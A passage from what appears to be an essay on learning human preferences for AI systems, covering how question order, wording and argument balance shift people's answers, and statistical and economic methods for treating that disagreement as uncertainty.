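Noise can't readily explain this, since it would have affected all four groups alike. The researchers also rotated the order of the dilemmas and of the questionnaire forms, so neither order explains the gap. They can't say which part of the procedure was responsible. Chatting took almost four minutes longer than reading, and it may have brought up considerations that the fixed text left out. The result is an average over groups of 50, so it could come from a small change in most people or a large change in a few.

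A learner that questioned people straight after a conversation with a chatbot would have recorded more self-interested values than one that waited. Asking people what they thought of the chatbot would not have identified those most affected, because how much they liked or trusted it did not predict how far their answers shifted. Comparing chatbots would not have exposed the problem either, because all three shifted answers in the same direction, and their agreement would have made the learner more confident.

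### Sorting the results

| Result | What changed between the answers compared | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' labels (Reiter and colleagues) | Task design, with exact repeats for comparison | Procedure effect |
| Human labels of the same tweets | Task version, in different people | Procedure effect on group averages, probably |
| Values after a chat or a fixed text (Rahman and colleagues) | Chat or text, assigned at random | Procedure effect on group averages |
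| Reactor requests (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Wording, in the same people | Procedure effect, if the requests are equivalent |
| Security requests (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Wording, in the same people | Cannot tell |
| Kidney choices (Boerstler and colleagues; Keswani and colleagues) | Layout and occasion together | Cannot tell |
| Identical chatbot answers judged again | Occasion only | Noise, or a change of mind |
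| Lenient annotators and flipped verdicts | The people themselves | Neither |

At least on average, then, procedure can shift human judgments of the kind that AI systems learn from. We still don't know how many people have firm views that reverse with the procedure, as Maria's do, because none of these studies measured both noise and procedure effects in the same people.

Collecting the missing data need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators rate 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. To test wording for even less, they suggest showing each version to different annotators, but this detects only the wording effects that most people share. Finding people like Maria requires showing both versions to the same annotator, ideally some days apart, which they recommend as an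 optional extra for some annotators.

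## How can disagreement between procedures be counted as uncertainty?

Suppose a learner has the data that the existing studies lack: one person's answers to the same question under several procedures, with several repeats of each. It can then treat every answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = preference + procedure effect + noise

The procedure effect is the amount by which one way of asking raises or lowers the person's answers. It stays the same each time the learner asks that way, while the noise changes every time. Statisticians call this a random-effects model and use it, for example, to analyse medical trials in which patients at the same hospital have something in common.

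Write τ² for the variance of the procedure effects and σ² for the variance of the noise. If the learner uses P procedures and repeats each one R times, the average of all the answers varies around the preference with a variance of

τ²/P + σ²/(PR).

The average contains PR separate draws of noise but only P procedure effects. Extra repeats (larger R) therefore shrink the second term but not the first, which shrinks only when procedures are added.

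### One gamble, four ways of asking

In a hypothetical case, a learner estimates how much cash a 50/50 chance of $100 is worth to someone. The person answers five times under each of four questioning procedures, and the average answers for the procedures are $30, $34, $46 and $50. Within each procedure, the answers have a standard deviation of $6. The overall average is $40.

A learner that treats all 20 answers as noisy readings of one number calculates a standard deviation of about 10.1. Dividing by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 2.3 and a 95% interval of $40 ± 4.7. A learner that treats each procedure as a single observation has only four numbers (30, 34, 46 and 50), with a standard deviation of 9.5 and a standard error of half that. The multiplier for a 95% interval also rises from about 2.1 to 3.2, because four observations give a less reliable estimate of the spread.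 The resulting interval is $40 ± 15.

If somebody offers the person $46 for the gamble, the first learner will be confident that the person should sell. The second can't determine whether they should sell, or even whether they dislike risk, since its interval includes $50, the gamble's average payout.

More repeats would barely reduce the second learner's uncertainty. The variance of the four averages is 90.7, and noise should account for 36/5, or 7.2, of it, which leaves an estimate of 83.5 for τ². The variance of the overall average is therefore 83.5/4 + 36/20, or 20.9 + 1.8. Even endless repeats would remove only the 1.8. The first learner's interval, however, would shrink to about 45 cents either side of $40 after 500 repeats of each procedure, if the four averages stayed the same.

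The learner would do much better to use a different procedure for each of its 20 questions, which should give an interval of about ± 5. Pooling gives a similar interval because it treats every answer as if it came from a different procedure. But a learner that never repeats a procedure can't determine how much of the spread is noise.

### What the interval takes for granted

The ± 15 figure depends on assumptions about how the four procedures relate to all the reasonable ways of asking, and about how the procedures' effects relate to what the person wants. Other assumptions give very different intervals from the same 20 answers.

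| Assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The answers differ only by noise | $40 ± 4.7 |
| These four are the only reasonable procedures, and their effects cancel exactly | $40 ± 2.8 |
| These four are a random sample of reasonable procedures, whose effects cancel on average | $40 ± 15 |
| One reasonable procedure is right, and the learner doesn't know which | $40 ± 34 |
| The four procedures are really two pairs | $40 ± 102 |

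A learner can sometimes cover every procedure. For example, two options can be presented in only two orders, so the learner can try both instead of sampling. But the possible wordings and arguments are unlimited, so somebody has to choose which ones to use.

The last row could apply if one person wrote the arguments in the two procedures that averaged $30 and $34, and another wrote those in the other two. The learner would then have a sample of only two writers, with averages of $32 and $48, so the interval would be wider than the whole range from $0 to $100.

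The row above it shows where the proposal differs from the textbook model, in which procedure effects cancel if there are enough of them. Suppose a learner tried a hundred procedures, of which half averaged about $30 and half about $50. Under the model, it would arrive at $40 ± 2, an amount that none of the procedures had produced. As with Maria, the average is right only if the effects cancel. If half the procedures are sound and the other half misleading, the gamble is worth either $30 or $50, and the learner is confidently wrong. The ± 34 gives the range in which the average from one further procedure would probably fall, and this spread doesn't vanish as procedures are added. A learner that doubts whether the effects cancel should report the spread along with the average.

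None of these intervals allows for an effect that every procedure shares. Suppose all four asked the person to name a selling price, and naming a selling price adds $10 to any answer. The gamble is then worth $30, but the answers are the same as if it were worth $40 and naming a selling price had no effect. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem in annotation, where someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the designers meant something else.

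More data cannot solve this problem, and neither can a preference for simple explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagined a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation and has to explain that behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the person wants each outcome, and the planner covers the reasoning, habits and biases that turn wants into actions. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The person with the gamble might value it at $40, with procedure effects that cancel out, or at $30, with effects of $0, $4, $16 and $20. They might not care about money at all and have a fixed habit of naming these four sums, or they might want to lose money and always act against that want.

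Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last two accounts can't be dismissed in the usual way, as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. By this measure the habit account is among the simplest, because it requires little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account must also spell out the person's wants and particular biases. The backwards account is about as simple as the realistic one, since it just reverses both parts. This is not a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language and a contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

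They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions already. The variance model's normative assumption is that the effects of reasonable procedures cancel out. A learner can vary the procedure to find out whether different ways of asking push a person in different directions, but not whether they all push the person away from what they want.

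### When the answers are choices

Most feedback consists of choices between two options, which carry less information than prices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what a learner can infer from these choices. An even split could mean that every annotator wavers, that half of them firmly prefer each option, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to choose anyway. If each anonymous annotator makes only one forced choice, the learner can't distinguish these three cases, however many annotators take part. The paper proves that asking the same annotators twice separates firm disagreement from wavering, and that letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference; the learner needs both to tell all three cases apart.

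The result about repeats compares how often answers from different annotators disagree with how often answers from the same annotator disagree. The gap is exactly half the variance that comes from lasting differences. The same algebra applies with procedures in place of annotators. Maria takes the safe option 90% of the time after one order of arguments and 10% of the time after the other. If the learner picks two of her answers without regard to order, they conflict half the time. If both come from the same order, they conflict only 18% of the time, so the gap is 32 percentage points. For Ben, both figures are 50%, so the gap is zero.

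This comparison assumes that repeated answers are independent. Someone who repeats an earlier answer from memory will seem less noisy than they are, and the learner will attribute too much of the variation to the procedure.

How people choose when they have no preference also matters. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people in effect toss a coin, but people might instead follow a rule such as always taking the first option. Their answers would then depend entirely on the order of the options, even though the order was not distorting any preference.

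*Utility Engineering* defends pooling a language model's answers over both orders of the options by arguing that a model that always picks the first option is expressing indifference. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever came first. In either order, though, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Counting answers that always favored the first option as 50–50 also improved the researchers' predictions of choices they had held back from the analysis.

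A slight pull towards the first option would produce the same pattern, but it could only tip a close choice, so 50–50 would still be a fair summary. Varying the sum of money provides evidence that the choice is close. The average alone does not, because it would hide a strong preference that reversed with the order of the options.

The same test could be tried on Maria. If adding $1,000 to the safe prize of $1 million were enough for her to take it whichever order she heard the arguments in, the order was only breaking a near tie. If it took an extra $2 million, her conflicting answers would reflect a serious disagreement about what the options are worth to her.

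### Learning a spread of values

A standard learner in RLHF gives each option a single score, and the larger the difference between two scores, the more confidently it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring option. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens to these scores when people's choices depend on factors missing from the learner's data. These factors, which they call hidden context, include who the annotator is, what standard they were applying, and any irrationality in their judgement, so an unrecorded procedure would count too.

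"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that the standard learner in effect ranks options by vote, counting how often each option beats the others on average and ignoring by how much. In the paper's example, a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions learns from customers who mostly have high incomes. These customers would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. Pooling procedures has the same effect. If three wordings lead a person to favour one option slightly and a fourth leads them to favour the other strongly, the first option wins, and this result depends on how many wordings of each kind the designer wrote.

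Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average value, even with unlimited data. The learner in the gamble example could average the answers meaningfully because they were prices rather than comparisons.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores. One version describes the range with a mean and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. The range represents variation due to hidden context, so it need not narrow to a point as data accumulates. A learner needs this property to keep procedure uncertainty.

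They tested the method on choices between chatbot answers. For half the data, annotators had picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one, but the learner had no labels showing which was which. With the mean-and-variance version, differences between the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the learner was trained only on the helpfulness data, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data. Training on both lowered the figure to 53%, which showed that the learner was missing information relevant to the choices.

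The ranges also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. On these prompts, a standard learner trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional learner that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers (66% against 68%). The improvement came from using the low end, because the same learner preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when it used the middle of the range.

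The range is too broad a measure of procedure uncertainty, though, because it counts random wavering as hidden context. Ben's indecision would widen it just as Maria's reversals would. Given only each person's pooled choices, the method would produce identical ranges for the two of them.

Separate ranges also don't record which scores belong together. Suppose that after one order of arguments Maria values the safe option at 1 and the risky one at 0, and that after the other order the values are reversed. Each option then has a range from 0 to 1. The learner would have no record that exactly one option is worth 1 under each order, and would consider it possible that both are worthless. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make this criticism and propose learning a set of complete reward functions instead. Their program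 repeatedly shuffles the recorded choices and goes through them in order. At each choice, it discards the candidate functions that fail to predict it, unless all the remaining candidates fail. Different shuffles favour different functions, so separate members of the set come to represent conflicting choices. For Maria, the set should contain one function for each order. However, the supporting theorem assumes that answers contain no noise, and real slips could add functions that describe nobody's view.

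Other researchers have tried to identify the hidden context. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that a range of scores can't predict what a particular user wants. Their learner infers a description of the user from a few of their choices, then uses it to predict the rest. They report gains of 10 to 25% over earlier methods on language tasks. But if each user saw only one wording, the learner couldn't separate the effect of the wording from the user's preferences, and might include that effect in its description of the user.

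More recent work has continued to replace single scores with distributions. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for using distributions throughout RLHF, so that an AI system can give less credit to answers whose value is in doubt. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines data in which several people judged the same answers, and finds that their judgements often form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering slightly around an average. Its learner can represent distributions with several peaks, and does so more often where people disagree more. If procedures disagree in the same way, a bell curve would describe their results poorly. Fitted to averages of $30, $34, $46 and $50, it would treat $40 as the most likely value of the gamble, although the nearest averages were $34 and $46.

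These methods were designed mainly for data with no record of the source of the disagreement. A learner that itself varies the procedure can label each answer with the procedure that produced it, so it doesn't need to guess the source.

### Rankings that no procedure reverses

Economists faced the problem of conflicting choices earlier, because they traditionally judge whether a policy makes people better off by what those people would choose. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes keeping only the rankings on which a person's choices agree. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If the circumstances change which option the person picks, the two remain unranked.

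They separate the circumstances from the options by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. When the person chooses and which option they saw first belong to the circumstances. This test suits a learner that will choose on someone's behalf.

In the gamble example, suppose the four averages are the prices at which the person would switch. Whichever procedure the learner used, the person would then take any sure sum above $50 over the gamble, and the gamble over any sure sum below $30. Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves sums between $30 and $50 unranked against the gamble. This range resembles the statistical interval of $25 to $55, but adding procedures can never narrow it. A fifth procedure that averaged $20 would extend it down to $20. The statistical interval usually narrows as more procedures are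 added, because the statistical method, unlike Bernheim and Rangel's, relies on the assumption that the procedures' effects cancel.

Bernheim and Rangel also proved that the rankings that survive never form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so any finite menu contains at least one option that no other option beats. Any other rule that never overrules a person's choice, they proved, must leave at least as many pairs unranked. When the inconsistencies are small, the results are close to those of standard economics.

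Noise is a more serious problem for a learner because a single slip is enough to remove a ranking. Someone who takes the safe option 99% of the time has a 63% chance of taking the risky one at least once in a hundred choices. The learner would first have to filter out the noise by repeating each procedure and comparing the typical answers.

The method also yields little if too many procedures count. Bernheim and Rangel allow for removing choices made when the person evidently misunderstood the options. If someone chooses differently when part of the description is in writing, but the room was too dark to read, the choice made after hearing the description is the better guide. Similarly, American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road have misjudged where the traffic is coming from, so their choice doesn't show what they prefer. The reason for removing these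 choices is evidence about how people processed information. Such evidence would be harder to find when people choose differently because they heard two fair arguments in a different order.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking a person which of their conflicting choices to respect doesn't resolve the conflict, because the answer is another choice, made in its own particular circumstances. Suppose someone choosing lunch a day ahead picks a salad, but picks a burger when lunch arrives. If they also decide a day ahead which choice should count, they are again choosing in advance, and the dispute is about whether choices made in advance deserve more trust. Asking them which kind of decision should settle that dispute would call for yet another choice, and so on without end.

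Bernheim and Rangel treat choices as the guide to a person's welfare, whether or not anything lies behind those choices. Where choices conflict, they consider the guidance ambiguous, so they interpret the unranked range as ambiguity rather than as doubt about a hidden preference. A learner can use their rankings under either interpretation.

### Getting more from people who choose consistently

Keeping only the rankings that hold under every procedure leaves the other choices uninterpreted, and it requires observing the same person's choices under different procedures. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much more a researcher can learn about preferences by adding assumptions, even when each person chooses only once. In the paper, a frame is a feature of the procedure that affects choices but not preferences.

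In their example, 40% of customers let an internet company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Four assumptions turn these figures into information about preferences:

- The default does not affect what customers want.
- The customers who face each default are otherwise alike, as they would be under random assignment.
- Customers who would make the same choice under either default prefer what they choose.
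- The default never pushes anyone away from the default option.

It follows that the 40% who opted in would also have shared their data under the other default, and that the 35% who opted out would have withheld it under either. Together they make up 75% of customers, and 53% of this group prefer to share. The remaining 25% go along with the default, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. Between 40% and 65% of all customers could therefore prefer to share, depending on how many of that 25% do.

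Goldin and Reck then applied the method to an American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation rose from 49% to 86%. About 63% of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and of these 78% preferred to enrol. How much this reveals about the whole workforce depends on the researcher's other assumptions.

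| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only | At least 35% |
| All four | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and wanting to enrol goes with choosing consistently | 49% to 78% |
| All four, and among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, consistency is unrelated to preference | 75% |
| All four, and among similar employees, those with more at stake are the ones who choose consistently | 69% |

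The third row has some support in the data, since groups with more consistent employees also contained more who preferred to enrol. The last two rows give exact figures only because they rely on an assumption about the preferences of people whose choices followed the default.

Averaging over the two defaults would have given 67.5%. Employees who go along with the default count as evenly split in this average, which pulls it towards 50% and away from the 78% found among those who choose consistently. Goldin and Reck note that the same would happen in a referendum if officials gave half the voters one wording and half another. A measure that needed a supermajority could fail because some voters' choices depended on the wording.

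The fourth assumption is plausible for defaults but less so for wording and arguments. Some people react against an argument that persuades others, and the two requests about security flaws that Ghafouri and colleagues compared may have alarmed different people. Without the fourth assumption, most people could choose one option under both frames even though most people prefer the other.

The third assumption fails when the same bias operates under every frame. If an employee stays out of the pension plan under both defaults because retirement seems too distant to worry about, they still count as preferring to stay out. The variance model can't detect this shared effect either.

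A learner that observes one person under several procedures can see which choices are consistent, so it doesn't need the fourth assumption to find them. For the inconsistent ones, it would still need evidence from elsewhere. It might look at people who resemble Maria in age, income and other choices, and who take the same option after either order of arguments. If 70% of them took the safe option, the learner could put the chance that she prefers it at 70%. It would have used her own answers only to find that they depend on the order of the arguments.

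## How should order, wording and balance be varied?

A learner finds out that Maria's answers depend on the order of the arguments only if its designer varies the order. The designer will choose better variations with some idea of why order affects people even when they hear both arguments, as Maria does.

### When the last argument weighs most

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn offered one explanation in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a claim with some degree of belief between 0 and 1, and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence. Evidence for the claim closes part of the gap between the belief and 1. Evidence against it removes part of the belief. If S is the current belief and s is the strength of the new evidence, the belief becomes

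S + s(1 − S) after evidence for the claim, and

S − sS after evidence against it.

The full model also allows for people who are more sensitive to one kind of evidence than the other. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 that the safe option would suit them better. They then hear one argument for it and one against, each with strength 0.5.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second |
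|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The person ends up leaning towards whichever side was presented last, which psychologists call a recency effect. The argument against halves the person's current belief, so it lowers that belief by more when the argument for has already raised it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which the stronger the current belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it.

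Under Bayes' rule, the standard for updating beliefs in probability theory, the order of the arguments does not affect the final belief. An argument that moves someone from a probability of 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds. An equally strong argument on the other side divides the odds by three, so the person ends at 0.5 whichever argument comes first.

With one argument on each side, the model's final beliefs under the two orders always differ by the product of the arguments' strengths (here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), whatever the person's initial belief. Strong arguments on both sides should therefore produce the largest order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a pattern of this kind. Conflicting evidence produced recency, which was stronger when the items were further apart in value and persisted even after training meant to help people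 understand the task. The model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes in applying it to auditors, who revise their view of a company's accounts as they go.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people either. *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, by Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, found that the order of information affected how experienced tax professionals judged ambiguous cases, but the client's preference did not. The reverse was true of inexperienced professionals. A designer who tested only one of these influences would have concluded that one group was stable and the other unstable, when each was sensitive to one influence but not the other.

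The model describes beliefs, so applying it to preferences is an extension. Its recency prediction applies when people give an estimate after each piece of evidence, the case Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. For a short series of simple items with a single judgement at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expected the first items to weigh more. A learner that asks for a judgement after each item may therefore see the opposite order effect from one that asks only at the end.

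### When the first reason crowds out the rest

Maria sides with the argument she hears first, which fits query theory better. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) proposed this theory in *Aspects of Endowment* to explain why people who own something, such as a mug, typically demand at least twice as much to sell it as other people will forgo in cash to get one. According to the theory, people work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions and recalling reasons in answer, and the reasons they recall first make later ones harder to recall. Sellers start with reasons to keep the mug, while people choosing between the mug and cash start with reasons to take the money.

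The researchers asked sellers and choosers to list their thoughts. The lists differed between the two groups in the expected way and predicted their prices. The researchers then told people which kind of reason to list first. Reversing the usual order could eliminate the price gap between sellers and choosers, and changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who did not own the item.

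*Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) found the same effect with gift certificates. People are more impatient when asked to delay a reward than when offered the chance to get a later one sooner, even though the dates and sums are the same. Listing the reasons in the reverse of the usual order removed this difference. Telling people what to think about first may hint at the desired answer, but another experiment, which tested memory indirectly, also supported the idea that some reasons were blocking others.

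Someone who reconsiders a choice both listens to arguments and recalls their own reasons, so a designer can't assume that the first or the last argument will have the most influence.

Wording can also change which reasons come to mind first. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) offered 898 Americans a choice between otherwise identical products, one of which carried a surcharge for carbon emissions. Calling the surcharge a tax rather than an offset changed the choices of Republicans and independents but not Democrats. The researchers traced the difference to the order in which people thought of reasons for and against paying.

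### Testing the variations together

If the effect of wording depends partly on order, varying them one at a time may misjudge both. A crossed design runs every combination. For a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it might include two orders of argument, two wordings, and three sets of arguments (one for each option, two for the sure sum and one for the gamble, and the reverse), which makes twelve procedures. The design needs both uneven sets because using only one would give one option more arguments across the study as a whole.

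The two wordings should state the same facts, one as a gain and the other as a loss. In *Frames, Biases, and Rational Decision-Making in the Human Brain*, De Martino, Kumaran and colleagues (2006) told 20 people they had received a sum such as £50, then had them choose between a gamble and a sure option worded as either "keep £20" or "lose £30". People gambled 43% of the time with the "keep" wording and 62% of the time with the "lose" wording.

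The belief-adjustment model shows what the uneven sets would add. In this table, everyone starts at 0.5 and every argument has a strength of 0.5.

| Arguments about the safe option | For first | Against first | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for, one against | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| One for, one against | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One for, two against | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

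If a learner varied only the order, using the even set, beliefs would range from 0.38 to 0.63. Testing each order with each balance widens the range to between 0.19 and 0.81. Order also has a larger effect when the arguments are uneven. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variation depends on the setting of another.

The number of versions in a crossed design grows quickly as features are added. *Using Fractional Factorial Designs to Untangle the Effects of Patient Decision Aids* (Fagerlin, Nair and colleagues, 2005) describes a plan to vary five features of an online decision aid for women at high risk of breast cancer who were considering tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent it. One feature was whether the drug's risks or its benefits came first. Others, according to Zikmund-Fisher, Derry and colleagues, were whether the aid used pictures to show risks and whether it included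 risk estimates for other diseases. Fully crossing five features with two settings each takes 32 versions, but a fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of them.

The saving has a price, which is easiest to see with three features. Suppose order, wording and balance have two settings each, and the designer runs only four of the eight combinations:

| Order | Wording | Balance |
|---|---|---|
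| First | First | First |
| First | Second | Second |
| Second | First | Second |
| Second | Second | First |

Wording and balance match whenever order is at its first setting and differ whenever it is at its second, so the learner can't distinguish an effect of order from an interaction between wording and balance. With five features, using a well-chosen half of the 32 versions avoids this problem if interactions among three or more features are negligible.

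In the tamoxifen study, the effect of order depended on what other information women received. *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (Ubel et al., 2010) reports that, among 663 women who used the aid, those who read about the risks first thought more favourably of tamoxifen than those who read about the benefits first, a recency effect. Women who also received information about competing health risks showed no order effect. The researchers would have concluded that order was harmless if they had given everyone this context, and would have missed a way to reduce the bias if they had given it to no one.

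Every woman had read about both the risks and the benefits, so covering both sides was not enough to remove the order effect. Perhaps the figures for other diseases gave the women something to compare tamoxifen's risks with, so they relied less on the contrast with what they had just read. This result is about how the women viewed the drug, so it does not show that the right context makes their choices independent of order.

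### When averaging two orders works

Counterbalancing, or using each order equally often, is the usual protection against order effects. In the first worked example, it averages 0.375 and 0.625 to get 0.5, which matches Bayes' rule, but it works there because the person started in the middle.

Someone who starts at 0.8 and hears the same two arguments moves to 0.9 and then 0.45 in one order, and to 0.4 and then 0.7 in the other. The two final values average 0.575. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong opposing arguments would have left this person at 0.8. Both orders pushed the belief down, one by 0.35 and the other by 0.10, and averaging removes only the part of the two effects that is equal and opposite. Someone who starts at 0.2 would average 0.425. If the model is right, a learner that counterbalances the order and averages the results will make people with firm views look close to indifferent.

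Real arguments can also move people more in one direction than the other. Gibson (1998), in *A Sober Second Thought*, presented Russians with arguments against the positions they had just taken on the rights of groups they disliked. People who had been willing to tolerate the group changed their position more readily than people who had not. Presenting arguments for and against tolerance equally often would therefore have made the average position less tolerant than it was at the start.

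A designer can check whether the average of the two sequences is a fair summary by adding a procedure in which people read both arguments side by side and answer once. If the person who started at 0.8 then answers near 0.8, outside the range of the two sequences, that is a reason to doubt the average. An answer within the range would support the average, but more weakly, because reading the arguments side by side may have its own effect.

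### Nobody can unhear an argument

To find out whether Maria's choices reverse, the learner must ask her under both orders, but by the second time she has already heard all the arguments. In trials that give each patient two drugs in turn, the first drug's influence on the second drug's results is called carry-over. Researchers can often wait for the first drug to leave the body, but the effect of hearing an argument may never wear off.

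Carry-over from one session to the next can make people look more consistent than they are. Suppose Maria rates the safe option on a scale of 0 to 100. Hearing the case for safety first adds 10 points to her rating and hearing the case for risk first subtracts 10, so the true difference is 20. If she hears safety first in one session and risk first in the next, and half of the first effect lasts, her rating will be 10 points up and then only 5 points down, a difference of 15. Someone who hears the two orders in the opposite sequence also shows a difference of 15, so alternating the sequence across people doesn't correct the error.

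**Spacing the sessions** works only if the effect of the earlier session fades while the preference stays the same. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found that when days or weeks separated competing political messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. But people who evaluated the messages carefully as they received them had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first. A learner designed to elicit reflective choices encourages this kind of careful evaluation, so spacing may work worst on the answers it is most meant to collect. Long gaps also leave time for the drift in people's views that Keswani and colleagues observed.

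Treating a lasting effect as contamination raises a further difficulty. If an argument taught Maria something she had overlooked, its effect ought to last. The extra weight the argument gained from being heard first should fade, but the learner has no simple way to separate the two.

**Randomly assigning each person one order** avoids carry-over altogether, but it reveals only group averages. Suppose 70% of people choose safety after one order and 40% after the other. The share who would choose differently under the two orders could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone affected moves the same way, to 90%, if 60% of people move one way and 30% move the other. To apply the average to Maria, the learner has to assume that she responds as the group does.

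**Matched problems** replace the original choice with another that should raise the same issue, so that the person sees each order or wording with a fresh case. De Martino and colleagues could measure the effect of wording within each person partly because their subjects made many similar choices with varying sums. This method assumes that the person has equivalent preferences in the matched cases, which is doubtful for pairs like the two requests about nuclear reactors that Ghafouri and colleagues compared. It also suits wording better than arguments, because a person can remember an argument from one problem and apply it to the next. Savage's case for ignoring shared outcomes, for example, applies to every problem of Allais's type, whatever the prizes.

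**Predicting the answers** to procedures that nobody runs would avoid carry-over completely, and Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals depend on such predictions. This assumes that a model can predict how a particular person would respond to arguments they haven't heard. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used two-hour interviews to build language-model simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. They also reproduced the average results of four of five experiments, the same four that replicated with the participants themselves.

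These results are encouraging for group averages, but predicting reversals is harder. Researchers can check a forecast only for the order Maria actually heard first. In the comparison by Reiter and colleagues, language models' labels also depended more on task design than people's did, so a simulated Maria could reverse where the real one would not.

A sensible study would combine the first two remedies. Each participant would answer in a randomly assigned order, and some would return weeks later to answer in the other order. The first session gives an average order effect free of carry-over. If that effect is 20 points but the returning participants' answers shift by only 15, the 5-point gap estimates how much of the effect carry-over, along with any drift or memory of past answers, has hidden. The learner could then treat small reversals in individuals with caution, and use simulation only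 for combinations too numerous to test.

### Does hearing both sides help?

Political scientists have compared one-sided and two-sided presentations more directly than value-learning researchers have. They call an emphasis on one consideration a frame. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked Americans whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% were in favour when the question stressed free speech, compared with 45% when it stressed the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations were more likely to take the position that fitted their own values, which the researchers had measured separately.

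This is better evidence than the narrowing of the 40-point gap alone, because two-sided questions could also have narrowed the gap by confusing everyone. Confusion would have weakened the link between people's values and their answers. However, the measure of values also came from survey questions, which may have had wording effects of their own.

In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) extended the result to wordings that state identical facts. In one problem, for instance, one version gave the employment rate and the other gave the unemployment rate. Some participants also read the opposite version, and some discussed the problem with people who had read it. Both arrangements greatly reduced the effect of wording and often removed it.

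Presenting both sides does not always produce balance, however. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested combinations of strong and weak arguments about controlling urban growth and about a rally by an extremist group. Other people had rated the arguments' strength beforehand. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, and a weak argument set against a strong one could push people further towards the strong argument's side. A designer who only matches the number of arguments or words on each side could therefore produce a set that heavily favours one side despite looking even.

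Balance has to mean giving each side the same chance to make its best case, perhaps with AI debaters supplying the arguments, even if one side then wins easily. Matching the arguments for persuasiveness is not a full solution. Savage's and Allais's arguments were fairly well matched in persuasiveness at Osnabrück, but the case against drinking a glass of bleach is much stronger than the case for it. A learner that weakened the stronger case until the two were equally persuasive would hide which choice is better supported.

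### Which variations should count?

A learner should count disagreement as uncertainty only when it comes from a variation that the person would agree should not matter. People seem to recognise such variations even when they are affected by them. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky describe people who preferred a certain outcome when a problem was worded in terms of lives saved, and a gamble when it was worded in terms of lives lost. When shown the conflict, people were typically puzzled. After rereading both versions, they still felt drawn to their original answers but also wanted to give the same answer to both. They accepted that the wording should not matter but had not discovered which option they preferred, so the learner should record uncertainty about their preference.

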